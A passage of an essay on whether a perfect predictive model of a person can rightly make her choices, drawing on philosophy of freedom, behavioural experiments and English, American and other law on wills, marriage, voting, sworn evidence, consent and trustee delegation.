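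A perfect predictive model of Maria can't help her choose better than she would on her own. Its main advantage is that it saves her effort, which Raz accepts as a reason to follow an authority where doing so has no serious drawbacks. Maria risks a worse marriage if she turns down the matchmaker, but turning down a model of herself would only take some time and worry. So even where she would be right to defer to an expert, she may have little reason to defer to a perfect copy of her own judgement.

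It is hard to say which decisions are more important to make for oneself. The answer doesn't depend only on how much is at stake. Most people are happy to leave doses to a pharmacist, even though a wrong dose can kill, but people often insist on choosing their own curtains, which hardly matter.

Choosing something is sometimes part of what makes it good. Friendship consists partly in two people seeking each other out, so a friend whom an agent had selected and cultivated for Maria would not yet be much of a friend. The same is true of religious faith, and perhaps of a vocation. It also matters who would be harmed by a mistake. A mother who works out her child's dose herself can't defend this by saying that she values her independence, because the child would suffer from an error. Maria can leave the technique of an operation to her surgeon, but she should decide for herself whether to have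 it.

These judgements vary between societies. Where parents arrange marriages, many people think the aim is to choose a good husband, and that experienced relatives are more likely to do so. Raz tied the value of personal autonomy to living in a society whose institutions, including marriage and work, presuppose individual choice. His account explains why Maria has reason to choose her own job, but it gives no reason to think that people in every society do.

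### A paradox about the value of freedom

Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that freedom of choice is often useful but has no value in itself. He compares someone who chooses to buy insurance with someone who is forced to buy the same insurance. If freedom is valuable in itself, the first person should be better off, even though both end up with the same policy at the same price. Asking Maria differs from acting on a perfect prediction of her answer in much the same way.

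Suppose that the insurance might also be available free. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or skip it, but anyone rational would prefer to get it free. Gustafsson thinks that people who value freedom for its own sake should accept five conditions:

- If rational people can disagree about which of two options is better, having both offers more valuable freedom than having only one.
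- Adding options that any rational person would rank below one already available doesn't make the freedom more valuable.
- Adding options never makes it less valuable.
- A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, so no such situation offers more valuable freedom than another.
- If one set of options offers freedom at least as valuable as a second, and the second as a third, then the first does so compared with the third.

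Let *b*, *s* and *f* stand for buying, skipping and getting the insurance free, and let *F* be the value of the freedom that a set of options offers. The conditions then lead to a contradiction:

1. Adding *b* and *s* to *f* does no harm, so *F*{*b*, *s*, *f*} ≥ *F*{*f*}.
2. It does no good either, because anyone rational prefers *f*. So *F*{*b*, *s*, *f*} = *F*{*f*}.
3. Adding *f* to *b* and *s* does no harm, so *F*{*b*, *s*, *f*} ≥ *F*{*b*, *s*}.
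4. Rational people can disagree about *b* and *s*, so *F*{*b*, *s*} > *F*{*b*}.
5. By steps 2 to 4, *F*{*f*} > *F*{*b*}.
6. But neither {*f*} nor {*b*} offers any choice, so *F*{*f*} can't be greater than *F*{*b*}.

Gustafsson would give up the condition behind step 4, the only one of the five that implies some freedom is more valuable than other freedom.

Thomas Hurka would reject step 2. He thinks that someone with ten options, nine of them bad, can reject the nine bad ones, and that this has some value. Gustafsson imagines offering an employee the right to cut her own salary to any lower figure. She could then turn down many pay cuts, but it is hard to see how this would benefit her.

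Others would reject step 3, because free insurance turns a serious choice into an obvious one. Robert Sugden, who published a similar paradox with Peter Jones in 1982, thinks people confuse how wide a range of preferences a set of options can satisfy with how significant a choice it requires. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we consider the two kinds of value together. He also finds it strange to say that someone is worse off overall for being offered another good option. Suppose a third employer offers Maria a job that anyone would rank just above the other two. If facing a hard choice were valuable in itself, the new offer might have harmed her, yet most people would congratulate her.

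This is a good argument against valuing options simply for being options. It is much weaker against Scanlon's reasons, because Gustafsson asks about freedom of choice itself and sets aside other values connected with choosing. Maria wants to decorate her own kitchen because of what the room would show about her. Gustafsson counts the development of a person's faculties as an instrumental benefit, so the argument doesn't refute Mill's either. If Gustafsson is right, *P* can still be large, but only because of something more specific than having had alternatives.

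One objection Gustafsson discusses helps the defender of delegation. Amartya Sen compares being ordered to spend Sunday reading *Cymbeline*, which he would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read a film star's memoirs. He thinks both orders reduce his freedom, but that it would be absurd to say they leave him equally unfree. Gustafsson answers that Sen must mean a broader freedom, to lead the life one would choose. A perfect agent always gives Maria what she would have chosen, so it preserves much of this broader freedom even when it leaves her nothing to choose.

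### Choices people are better off without

In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin lists ways an extra option can harm the person who has it. She has to find out about it and may regret what she does. Other people can put pressure on her and hold her responsible for a result that used to be a matter of luck. For example, once a pregnant woman can have a test for a genetic condition, her relatives may blame her for refusing it.

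A perfect agent would deal with the first of these problems but not with the pressure. If Maria's brother asks for a loan and she would give in on the third request, the agent will too. A trust she could not open would protect her much better. Dworkin concludes that what has value in itself is recognition as someone capable of making choices, which is close to Scanlon's symbolic reason.

Scanlon agrees that having a choice can be worse than not having one. His example is Sophie, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who arrives at Auschwitz with two children and has to say which of them will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then nobody could have taken the result to show that she loved one child more.

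A perfect predictive model would have given her little of that relief. If the guard had used one to predict her choice, she would not have had to say it aloud, but the result would still have depended on which child she would have saved, and she might have spent her life thinking about that. It would have been kinder if the guard had chosen on a whim or flipped a coin. Scanlon gives a milder case in which he would rather not decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, so that the result need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty. Using a model of him would also defeat that purpose, because its prediction would reflect how he weighs them.

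In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar studied real decisions of this kind using interviews with American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors ended life support. The American parents had generally made the decision themselves, while in France doctors usually had. The parents who had decided seemed to suffer more guilt and doubt. Because French and American hospitals differ in other ways, the researchers also ran three laboratory experiments in which people imagined being in the parents' position. Participants who made the decision themselves again felt worse than those for whom a doctor made the same decision. Even so, people tended to resent the idea of giving up the choice.

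Botti and colleagues attribute the extra distress to parents' feeling that they personally caused the death. Parents might feel this less strongly if an agent had decided for them, since they wouldn't have given the instruction. But French parents could tell themselves that the doctor had judged it best to stop treatment. An agent with a perfect model could tell parents only that they would have chosen to stop, which would comfort them differently, if at all.

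### Choosing to delegate

Someone who values autonomy can accept all of this, because delegating a decision is itself a choice. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin wrote that a person who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. If Maria cares about her garden and finds contracts tedious, leaving the contracts to an agent expresses her priorities as well as drafting them herself would. Scanlon observes that people also differ in how they value the choice of whether to have a choice.

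This is a strong reason for other people to let Maria delegate. Anyone who made her compare phone plans for the good of her character would be overruling her about how to spend her evening. It is a weaker reason for Maria to think she loses nothing by delegating. If the two jobs are worth thinking about, she misses the benefit of that thinking even if she delegates the choice freely, just as a person who freely chooses to skip a friend's wedding still misses the wedding.

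### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure process value by how much money people will give up for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which a participant could keep control of a joint project or let a partner run it. She had to state the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to hand over control. Her answer identified two gambles that she treated as equally attractive, one in which she kept control and one in which she gave it up. Later she put a price on the same two gambles with no control at stake. If she had cared only about money, the prices would have matched. On average, participants valued the gamble that had involved giving up control about 17% more highly, which means they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to keep control.

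In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Based on their own estimates of the odds, participants who wanted only to make money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, giving up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. An earlier version of the paper compared the participants with people whose estimates were accurate. It found that overconfidence explained some of the difference, but that 34% of it could be explained only by a taste for control.

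People who want control over a decision may really want to rely on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested this in France and Japan by comparing the desire for self-reliance with the desires for power and for independence from other people. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect.

The closest experiment to Maria's situation is in *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026). Each of the 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One always paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 with a 75% chance. The other paid 600 or a larger prize with equal chances, and the researchers varied the larger prize to find the amount at which the participant would consider the two lotteries equally good. They then offered her that pair and asked whether she would pay to choose between them herself or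 let a stranger choose. Since she considered the lotteries equally good, she could gain nothing from choosing beyond making the decision herself.

| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Indifferent | 19.1% | – |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

On average, participants gave up 5% of the expected value to choose for themselves. They gave up half as much when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger's choice, so part of their motive may have been to avoid having another person decide for them. Freundt and colleagues add that they can't distinguish a wish to choose from a dislike of leaving things to chance.

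None of these experiments gave participants a delegate that they knew would choose exactly as they would. People might treat such a delegate like a stranger, a coin toss or an extension of themselves. Many might also be satisfied with a small say in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* mentions research in which people avoided algorithms that predicted better than they did, unless they could influence the prediction slightly.

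Even a perfect experiment would measure only how much people want to choose. People also pay for lottery tickets and extended warranties, and this doesn't show that the purchases are good for them. Scanlon distinguishes the value that someone assigns to a choice from the value she should assign to it, given what she cares about and how well she chooses. Many economists would reject the distinction, because they think a person's good consists in getting what she prefers. On their view, process value is real for about half of the participants and negative for about a quarter. The same dispute applies to the parents' distress. It may show that they would have been better off without the decision, or that they understood how terrible the decision was.

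We can learn little about Maria's job offers from the size of these payments, because a lottery worth a few pounds matters far less to a person's life than a job. The variation between people is more useful. Scanlon thinks that moral rules have to rely on a rough common estimate of how much each kind of choice matters, partly because nobody knows what it is worth to each individual. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, objects that we sometimes know how differently people will respond to a choice, and should then take those differences into account. Maria's agent could do this, because a perfect model could also predict her answer to the question "Do you want to decide this yourself?" The agent could then ask her about the kitchen and the two jobs, and handle the phone plan itself. But it would also keep from her any decision she would rather avoid, including those she would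 later wish she had faced.

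## Acts the law reserves to the person

The law does not let Maria delegate some decisions, however much she would like to avoid them. She could authorise her agent in writing to marry for her, vote for her and draw up her will, but much of what it did would have no legal effect. The people who made these rules worried about dishonest relatives and careless clerks, and had no experience of a delegate that always chose as she would. If those were their only worries, the rules would serve no purpose when the delegate is a perfect predictive model.

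### Decisions that no attorney, deputy or judge can make

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows other people to make many decisions for an adult who lacks the capacity to make them. The person deciding may be an attorney she chose earlier, a deputy whom a court appoints, or a judge of the Court of Protection. Sections 27 and 29 list decisions that none of them can make for her under the Act:

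- consenting to marriage or a civil partnership
- consenting to sexual relations
- consenting to a divorce, or to the end of a civil partnership, on the basis of two years' separation
- consenting to a child's placement for adoption, or to an adoption order
- carrying out a parent's responsibilities, except over the child's property
- giving a consent under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Acts, which govern fertility treatment and the use of embryos
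- voting in an election for public office or in a referendum

Section 28 of the Mental Capacity Act bars anyone from using that Act to authorise treatment for a mental disorder when Part 4 of the Mental Health Act regulates the treatment.

The law lets others make some decisions for a person that have higher stakes than some of the acts it reserves to her. For example, an attorney can't vote for her in a council election, but he can refuse life-sustaining treatment for her, and so let her die, if the document that appoints him expressly allows it.

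The exclusion doesn't always prevent the result. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* consider a mother who lacks the capacity to consent to her child's adoption. No attorney, deputy or Court of Protection judge can consent for her, but adoption law has its own rules for dispensing with a parent's consent, so another family may still adopt the child. Under the Mental Health Act, doctors can also treat some detained patients who haven't agreed. In both cases the authorities acknowledge that they are acting without consent. Marriage and voting have no such procedure, so if a person can't decide to marry or vote, nobody can lawfully do it for her.

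A perfect model might show that a mother would have agreed to her child's adoption. A judge could reasonably count that in the adoption's favour, but he would still have to dispense with her consent, because he has no power to give it for her.

All these exclusions concern people who lack capacity. Maria has capacity, so whether she can authorise an agent depends on separate rules for each act.

### Choosing who inherits

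Judges in the English tradition have long held that a person may not delegate testamentary power, the power to decide who gets her property when she dies. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal traced the rule to Roman law, under which nobody could make a will through an agent.

The leading English case concerned Caleb Diplock, who left the residue of a large estate to whatever "charitable or benevolent" causes his executors chose. They gave more than £250,000 to about 140 institutions, all of them both charitable and benevolent. Some of his distant relatives then claimed the money.

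In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and others* (1944), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the relatives. English courts let executors choose among charities because "charitable" has a legal meaning that judges can use to check their choices, but "benevolent" has no legal meaning. Since Diplock had written "or", his executors could have picked causes that were benevolent but not charitable, so the whole gift failed. Lord Macmillan said that the choice of beneficiaries must be the testator's own. Lord Wright, who dissented, thought the two words overlapped so much that they described a single class.

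Nobody suggested that Diplock meant the money for anything other than charity. As far as anyone could tell, his executors had done exactly what he wanted, but that did not change the result.

The High Court of Australia applied the rule in *Tatham v Huxtable* (1950). Joseph Tatham had dictated his will to his executor, Edgar Huxtable. One clause let Huxtable distribute the rest of the estate among the beneficiaries already named and any others who "in my opinion" had done Tatham a service that deserved recognition. Two of the three judges held the clause void. Justice Kitto objected that the will gave no guidance on what counted as a service. Justice Fullagar thought the power to make a will was inherently one that an agent can't exercise.

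Chief Justice Latham disagreed, because Huxtable was one of the named beneficiaries and so could have kept everything. Someone who may give property to anyone, including himself, practically owns it, and all three judges accepted that a will can grant that power. The law therefore lets a man leave his whole estate to a friend and hope the friend will share it with deserving people, but it does not let him instruct the friend to find deserving people and pay them.

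The judges also had to decide whose opinion the clause referred to. Huxtable said he had muddled the dictation, and although the judges couldn't admit his evidence, they read "my opinion" as the executor's. Kitto found it almost inconceivable that a testator would choose beneficiaries by his own unexpressed opinion without giving a date for that opinion or any means of finding it out. A perfect predictive model of Tatham would be such a means, so with a date added, the clause would have made sense as Huxtable wrote it down.

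Since then, courts and legislatures have narrowed the rule. In *Re Beatty* (1990), Leonard Hoffmann, then a High Court judge, upheld an English will that let trustees give money and belongings to whomever they thought fit. He called the supposed rule against delegation a chimera, "a shadow cast by the rule of certainty". In his view, trustees may choose as long as a court can tell what they are allowed to do. New South Wales reached a similar position by statute. Under section 44 of its *Succession Act 2006*, a power to dispose of property isn't void as a delegation if it would have been valid in a document that took effect during the person's lifetime.

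It is unclear how much of the rule against delegation remains in England. St John's Chambers, whose barrister acted for the winning side, reports a 2016 case about a homemade will whose single operative sentence authorised the testator's father to dispose of all his possessions "as he feels appropriate". Mr Justice Newey treated this as an outright gift to the father, to which the rule would not apply, so he didn't have to decide whether Hoffmann was right.

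Suppose Maria signs a will leaving her house to whoever a named model predicts she would have chosen on the day of her death. Kitto accepted that a will can identify beneficiaries by a future event, even something another person does, provided that person isn't in effect making the will. If the law requires only that the beneficiary's identity be certain, a court that trusted the model might uphold the clause, because the model would give a definite answer. If Fullagar was right, the clause is invalid however accurate the model is, because it attempts to have an agent make her will.

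### A borrowed hand and a court's decision

Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 allows another person to sign Maria's will for her, in her presence and at her direction, as long as two witnesses are there. That person only carries out her decision.

English courts require an actual direction. In *Barrett v Bem* (2012), a dying man's hand shook too much for him to sign his will, so his sister, who was to inherit everything, signed for him. The Court of Appeal held the will invalid because he hadn't communicated, by words or gesture, that he wanted her to sign. He would very probably have said yes if asked, since he had just been trying to sign it himself.

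Yet a court can make an entire will for someone who lacks the capacity to make one. A paper from the Sydney barristers' chambers 2 Wentworth (2021) describes the procedure in New South Wales. The applicant must first get the court's leave and supply a lot of information about the case. The judge may revise the draft will and isn't bound by the rules of evidence. Under section 22 of the state's Succession Act, the judge must refuse unless, among other things, the proposed will is reasonably likely to be one the person would have made if she had been capable.

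That test depends on prediction. A perfect model would provide the best evidence, because the judge wouldn't have to reconstruct the person's wishes from old letters and relatives' conflicting accounts. English judges used to apply a similar test. In 1982, Sir Robert Megarry told them to imagine the actual patient, with her likes and dislikes, making a will with a solicitor's help during a brief lucid interval. Since the 2005 Act, they have instead asked what is in her best interests, so a perfect forecast of her choice would be strong evidence but might not decide the case.

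Statutory wills count against the view that only the testator can exercise testamentary power, because a judge authorizes them. They don't help Maria, though, because a court can do this only for someone who can't make their own will, much as doctors use substituted judgment only when the patient can't answer.

### Proxies at weddings

Montana allows a couple to marry without either of them attending the ceremony. Each can authorise a proxy in writing, and the officiant may marry them once satisfied that both are unable to attend and have consented. At least one of the couple must live in Montana or be on active duty in the armed forces, and many who use the procedure are soldiers abroad.

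Catholic canon law also permits marriage by proxy, under conditions set out in canon 1105. The person giving the mandate must specify whom they are marrying and choose the proxy, who can't delegate the task. If the absent bride changes her mind before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if neither the proxy nor the groom knows.

Under either system, the proxy only says the words, because the absent person has already chosen whom to marry and can still withdraw. If Maria told her agent to marry her to whichever of two suitors she would pick, canon law would reject the mandate because it didn't name a specific person. The reason is in Canon 1057, under which consent makes a marriage and "no human power" can supply it for someone else. On that view, marriage is non-delegable in the constitutive sense, although a proxy can stand in at the ceremony.

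Other countries also reserve the marriage ceremony to the couple themselves. The German Civil Code requires both partners to declare their consent in person and at the same time. The Catholic Church does not require this, so the rule is probably best explained by the need for proof and solemnity. A legislature may decide how much weight to give those aims.

### Proxies at elections

A voter in Great Britain who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy to vote for her. This resembles a proxy wedding in that she normally tells the proxy which candidate she wants. But the ballot is secret, so neither she nor the returning officer can check how he voted. The vote also counts if she tells him to choose the candidate himself.

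Proxy voting is an exception that lets a competent person hand over the decision itself, in practice if not in theory, though she still chooses the proxy. Section 29 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* stops anyone from deciding how to vote for a person who can't decide, so only the voter herself can give someone else this power.

Company law is more open about letting people delegate their votes. A shareholder can instruct her proxy on each resolution or let the proxy decide, and many let the chairman decide. Hardly anyone thinks this corrupts the company, perhaps because shareholders vote mainly to protect their own money, while citizens also help decide how everyone else will live.

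A personal agent can't be a proxy at a British election, because a proxy must be entitled to vote. A proxy can also act for no more than four people, of whom at most two can be voters living in the country. The limit makes it harder to collect votes from people who are careless or afraid. A perfect model of each voter wouldn't steal votes, but whoever ran millions of them could know the result, and each person's vote, before polling day. The secret ballot exists to stop employers, landlords and governments from learning how each person votes.

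Predicting how a person would vote "if asked" also leaves open whether she would have voted at all. About 40% of registered voters didn't vote in Britain's 2024 general election, and many of them would have named a party if asked. If agents voted for everyone who would have named a party, the election could produce a different government than if they voted only for people who would have gone to the polls. A perfect model could predict either behavior, but a legislature would have to decide which one counts as a person's vote.

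### Swearing that something is true

An affidavit is a written statement sworn to be true. English civil courts now mostly use witness statements, which end with a declaration of truth instead of an oath, and the witness must sign this declaration herself. If Maria sues her landlord, her lawyer can sign a similar declaration on the document that sets out her claim, confirming that she believes the claim is true and has authorised him to sign. He can't sign the declaration on her witness statement about what she saw in the flat.

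A claim sets out what a party means to prove, whereas evidence is supposed to come from someone who knows the facts. A perfect model of Maria would write exactly the statement she would have written, including any lie she would have told under oath, such as that the boiler never worked. That lie would be no worse for the court than the same lie from Maria. A defender of delegation could fairly argue that the judge receives the same information either way, and that the model can even predict her answers under cross-examination.

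But a witness also exposes herself to punishment. Under the Perjury Act 1911, a sworn witness commits a crime if she makes a material statement that she knows to be false or doesn't believe to be true. If the agent swears a statement about the boiler while Maria is asleep, she has made no statement. Parliament could make her liable anyway, but it would be punishing her for a lie she would have told but didn't, and few people would accept that as a ground for prison. Swearing is thus one of the clearest cases of an act that nobody else can perform for a person. A court could use the model to learn what Maria would swear to, but she still wouldn't be under oath.

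### Contracts between programs

Contract law is much more permissive. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. *Automated transaction*, West Virginia's version of section 14, allows two such agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person. The model statute doesn't apply to wills.

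Software is well suited to making contracts because courts mostly judge an agreement by what each side outwardly did. A seller must be able to rely on an order without knowing the buyer's thoughts. The American statute's drafters described the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is responsible for the results.

A person's state of mind occasionally matters even when a program makes the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had made deals at roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the winning side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. If the program had instead learned to bargain from Maria's past behaviour, nobody would have written its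 strategy, and it would be harder to say whose knowledge counts.

*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) argues that European law reaches much the same result as the American statute through the ordinary rules for agents. Software has no legal personality, so when it clicks "I agree", the click binds Maria only if she gave it that authority. If the software exceeds her limits, the other side generally can't enforce the deal unless she let them reasonably believe it was authorised. The article is commentary, not a ruling, but its reading of agency law is conventional.

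So contract law does not prevent an agent from renewing Maria's phone plan, extending her lease or accepting the charity's job offer. If she should decide about the job herself, the reason lies outside contract law.

### Consent to the use of data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must indicate it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the website had ticked in advance didn't meet this standard, because a user might leave it ticked without having read it. A company would still lack valid consent even if it correctly predicted that 99% of its users would have ticked the box themselves.

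The regulation doesn't expressly settle whether an authorised agent can consent for an adult. It does allow one person to consent for another in some cases, since parents can do so for young children who use online services. An agent should be able to pass on Maria's answer to a particular university. Her open mandate, "say yes whenever I would", seems very unlikely to be valid, because agreeing to unknown uses by unknown organisations is neither specific nor informed.

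The mandate limited to university diabetes studies is harder to classify. The preamble to the GDPR allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research before the individual studies can be described. That supports Maria's mandate, but using her health records also requires *explicit* consent. A regulator might ask whether a prediction that she would agree to this study, however accurate, adds anything explicit to what she wrote in the mandate.

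Refusing is easier to automate than agreeing, because withholding consent doesn't require a specific and informed act. California already requires businesses to respect a signal that browsers send automatically to opt out of the sale of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept automated signals about tracking, including signals that give consent. But ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that 87% of American sites in one comparison ignored opt-out signals.

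### Proving that an agent has authority

Recent rules relevant to agents that buy or sign have focused on proof of authority. The EU's revised identity framework, eIDAS 2, introduces a digital wallet that can hold verifiable statements about a person. Rida gives the example of a statement that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y, which a shop could check before accepting an order. ITPro reports that Britain's trust framework for digital verification services includes guidance on showing who delegated authority, what it covered and when they granted it.

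Signatures are more closely tied to a human being. Under EU rules, only a natural person can be the signatory of an electronic signature. For the kinds of signature that carry the most legal weight, the signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the means of signing under her sole control. If Maria's agent can trigger her signature whenever it predicts that she would sign, she probably no longer has sole control. A company could avoid the problem by having her approve each signature on her phone, but she would then be signing herself rather than delegating the act to the agent.

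None of these measures requires an agent to predict well. A shop that checks the wallet learns that Maria authorised purchases up to €100, and it doesn't need to know whether she would have liked the shoes. Withdrawal is a weak point. An executive at an identity firm told ITPro that an agent's credentials may keep working after its authority has ended. In canon law, a late revocation makes a proxy wedding void. In commerce, the shop usually doesn't know that the authority has been withdrawn, and courts often protect the shop.

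### Which reasons would survive

In 1941 the American lawyers Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson asked why the law requires so much ceremony for wills. They found that it serves a ritual function, to make sure the person means it, an evidentiary function, to leave proof, and a protective function, to guard her against people who might press her to sign. Their classification also works quite well for the other acts, but it needs a fourth category, because the reason given for a rule is sometimes that the act would not be the same act unless the person did it herself.

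The table sorts the reasons on the assumption that everyone knows the model to be perfect.

| Act | Fraud and proof | Protection | Nature of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a will | Falls away: the model shows what she wanted | Survives: she might sign under pressure | Disputed between Fullagar and Hoffmann |
| Marrying | Falls away | Survives: forced marriages | Survives: only she can consent |
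| Voting | Theft of votes falls away | Survives: the secret ballot | Weak: a competent voter can already leave the choice to a proxy |
| Giving sworn evidence | Mostly falls away: her words are predictable | Survives: she shouldn't face punishment for words she never spoke | Survives: only she can take the oath |
| Consenting to data use | Falls away | Partly survives: companies could still mislead her | Survives if consent has to be an act |

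No test can confirm that a predictive model of a person is perfect, so a probate judge would have only the program's output and an expert's opinion of the program. A nephew might have altered the program. Until judges can tell a perfect model from one that has been altered, they have good reason to ask for a signature and two witnesses, which take little effort to provide.

Requiring people to act in person can protect them even when the model makes no errors. If the nephew has frightened Maria into favouring him, she would sign a draft he put in front of her, and a perfect model would predict this. A solicitor who sees her alone might notice that something is wrong. An agent could imitate this safeguard by predicting what she would sign after an hour alone with a solicitor, but someone has to choose which situation the agent predicts, and the nephew would choose a different one.

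Claims about the nature of an act are the hardest to judge, because lawyers often present a rule as inevitable until a legislature repeals it. Fullagar thought testamentary power was personal by its nature, and within a few decades New South Wales had relaxed the rule against delegating it and given judges power to make wills for people. A legislature could go further and let agents decide who inherits, and the heirs would own what they inherited just as securely. But it couldn't make it true that Maria had exchanged vows with a man she had never agreed to marry. It could only give them the tax treatment and pension rights of a married couple.

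The strongest case for changing the law concerns people who die without a will. Intestacy rules divide their property among relatives, based partly on what most people are thought to want. In 2014, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz suggested using data about individuals to personalise such default rules. If Maria died without a will, a perfect model could send her house to the niece she loved instead of a brother she hadn't spoken to for years. She would lose no decision she has under the present rules, because she could still prevent this by making a will.

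## Delegation by trustees, lawyers and others who act for someone else

When Maria votes or makes a will, she uses a power of her own. Trustees, lawyers and government ministers mostly use powers that someone entrusted to them, and courts have had to decide how much of that power they may pass on. Some of the rules only guard against bad choices, but others apply even if the substitute chooses exactly as the person entrusted with the power would have. This second group is the most relevant to a perfect predictive model.

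### The maxim against sub-delegation

Lawyers start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that a delegate may not delegate. Suppose Maria's father leaves £200,000 in trust for his grandchildren, the beneficiaries. He names his old friend Judith as trustee, so she will legally own the money but must use it for them. He lets her decide how much each child needs because he trusts her judgement. If she passes the whole job to her accountant, the children depend on someone their grandfather did not choose.

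The maxim also applies to public bodies. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, decided in 1956, a local board had the power to dismiss dock workers and let a committee decide one man's case. The House of Lords held that his dismissal had no legal effect.

Ministers are a partial exception. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have generally treated a civil servant's decision in a minister's name as the minister's own, because no minister could attend to everything a department does. The exception doesn't cover decisions that legislation requires a minister to make personally. In 1973 a junior minister ordered the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held the order invalid because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally, and it quashed Adams's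 convictions for trying to escape. The result didn't depend on whether the Secretary of State would have made the same order.

Strictly speaking, the maxim applies to Maria's agent and not to Maria, because nobody delegated to her the power to choose her phone plan. If the agent passed the choice to another firm's program, she could complain that she had never chosen that program. If both programs were perfect models of her, they would pick the same plan, so she would have no reason to fear a stranger's judgement, but the other firm would now have her data.

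### What trustees may hand to an agent

American law used to apply the maxim strictly to investments. Under the 1959 Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, a trustee could not properly let anyone else select investments (Langbein, 1994, *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*). Langbein, a Yale professor who helped to draft the reform, finds several purposes behind the old rule. It was meant to stop trustees from quitting without a court's permission by handing everything to someone else, to protect the rare trust that depends on one person's character, and to stop trustees from charging for work that the trust then paid an outsider to do.

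The rule allowed trustees to take professional advice as long as they formed their own view of it, but many only pretended to do so. They received a recommendation, agreed as a matter of routine and recorded a decision. Langbein regards this as effectively delegation. He compares managing a portfolio to stomach surgery and sees no reason to expect an ordinary trustee to be good at it. The trustees' routine agreement has the same weakness as Maria's approval of forty requests without looking at them.

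The Restatement reversed the rule in 1992. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted, lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee with comparable skills could properly delegate. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, a trustee must take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does this is generally not liable for the agent's mistakes. By contrast, a Washington court held in 1927 that a trustee who delegated was liable for any loss, whether or not the delegation had caused it. Some states have kept more of the old rule. Counsel Stack's *Delegation by trustee* reproduces the Illinois statute, which still begins with a duty not to delegate judgement and discretion, but makes an exception for a prudent trustee's delegations.

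England drew a firmer line. Before 2000, trustees needed express permission in the trust document to delegate either the choice of investments or the distribution of the money. According to the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000), the Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law, thought this could force trustees to break the rules in order to run a trust well. It recommended that trustees be able to delegate administrative powers but not distributive ones. Section 11 of the Act, in *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians*, leaves these functions with the trustees of a private trust:

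- deciding whether and how to distribute the trust's assets
- deciding whether fees and other payments come out of income or capital
- appointing a new trustee
- using any other power they have to delegate their functions or to appoint someone to hold the trust's property

Whether a bill is paid from income or capital can decide which beneficiary bears it, because often one beneficiary receives the income for life and another gets the capital afterwards. Charities have a different list of what trustees may delegate, because almost everything a charity does for people could count as distribution. Their trustees may delegate investment, most fundraising and carrying out decisions they have already taken.

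Trustees may delegate investment to an agent because people can judge it by standards that don't depend on who does it. Before a fund manager starts, the trustees must write a policy statement, which might cover how much income the fund should produce and any ethical limits on what it buys. They must then keep the manager's work under review. A manager would have no such standard for deciding whether a grandchild at medical school needs money more than one with a new baby, a decision Maria's father left to Judith.

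This reform gives little support for delegating to a predictive model. Parliament let Judith use a fund manager because he is likely to invest better than she would, but a perfect model of Judith would buy the same poor shares she would.

Using the model is more tempting for distributions, because Maria's father wanted Judith's judgement and the model reproduces it. *Turner v Turner* (1984) suggests that may not be enough. A man had made some relatives the trustees of a family trust, and for years they signed whatever he put in front of them without realising that they had any discretion. An English judge set the documents aside because the trustees had never considered what they were signing. On that reasoning, the grandchildren could challenge payments that Judith's model made without her, even if she would have paid each of them the same amount.

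English law is less absolute about distribution than section 11 suggests. Under section 25 of the *Trustee Act 1925*, an individual trustee can delegate all her functions by power of attorney for up to a year, for instance while she is abroad. She must notify her fellow trustees, and she is liable for her attorney's acts as if they were her own. A breach of section 11 doesn't cancel the agent's authority either. The 2000 Act protects outsiders who deal with him, even if the trustees gave him a function they should have kept, but the trustees have to make good any loss. So distribution, unlike marriage, can be valid when an attorney carries it out, and the law relies mainly on liability to make trustees careful.

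### What lawyers leave to their clients

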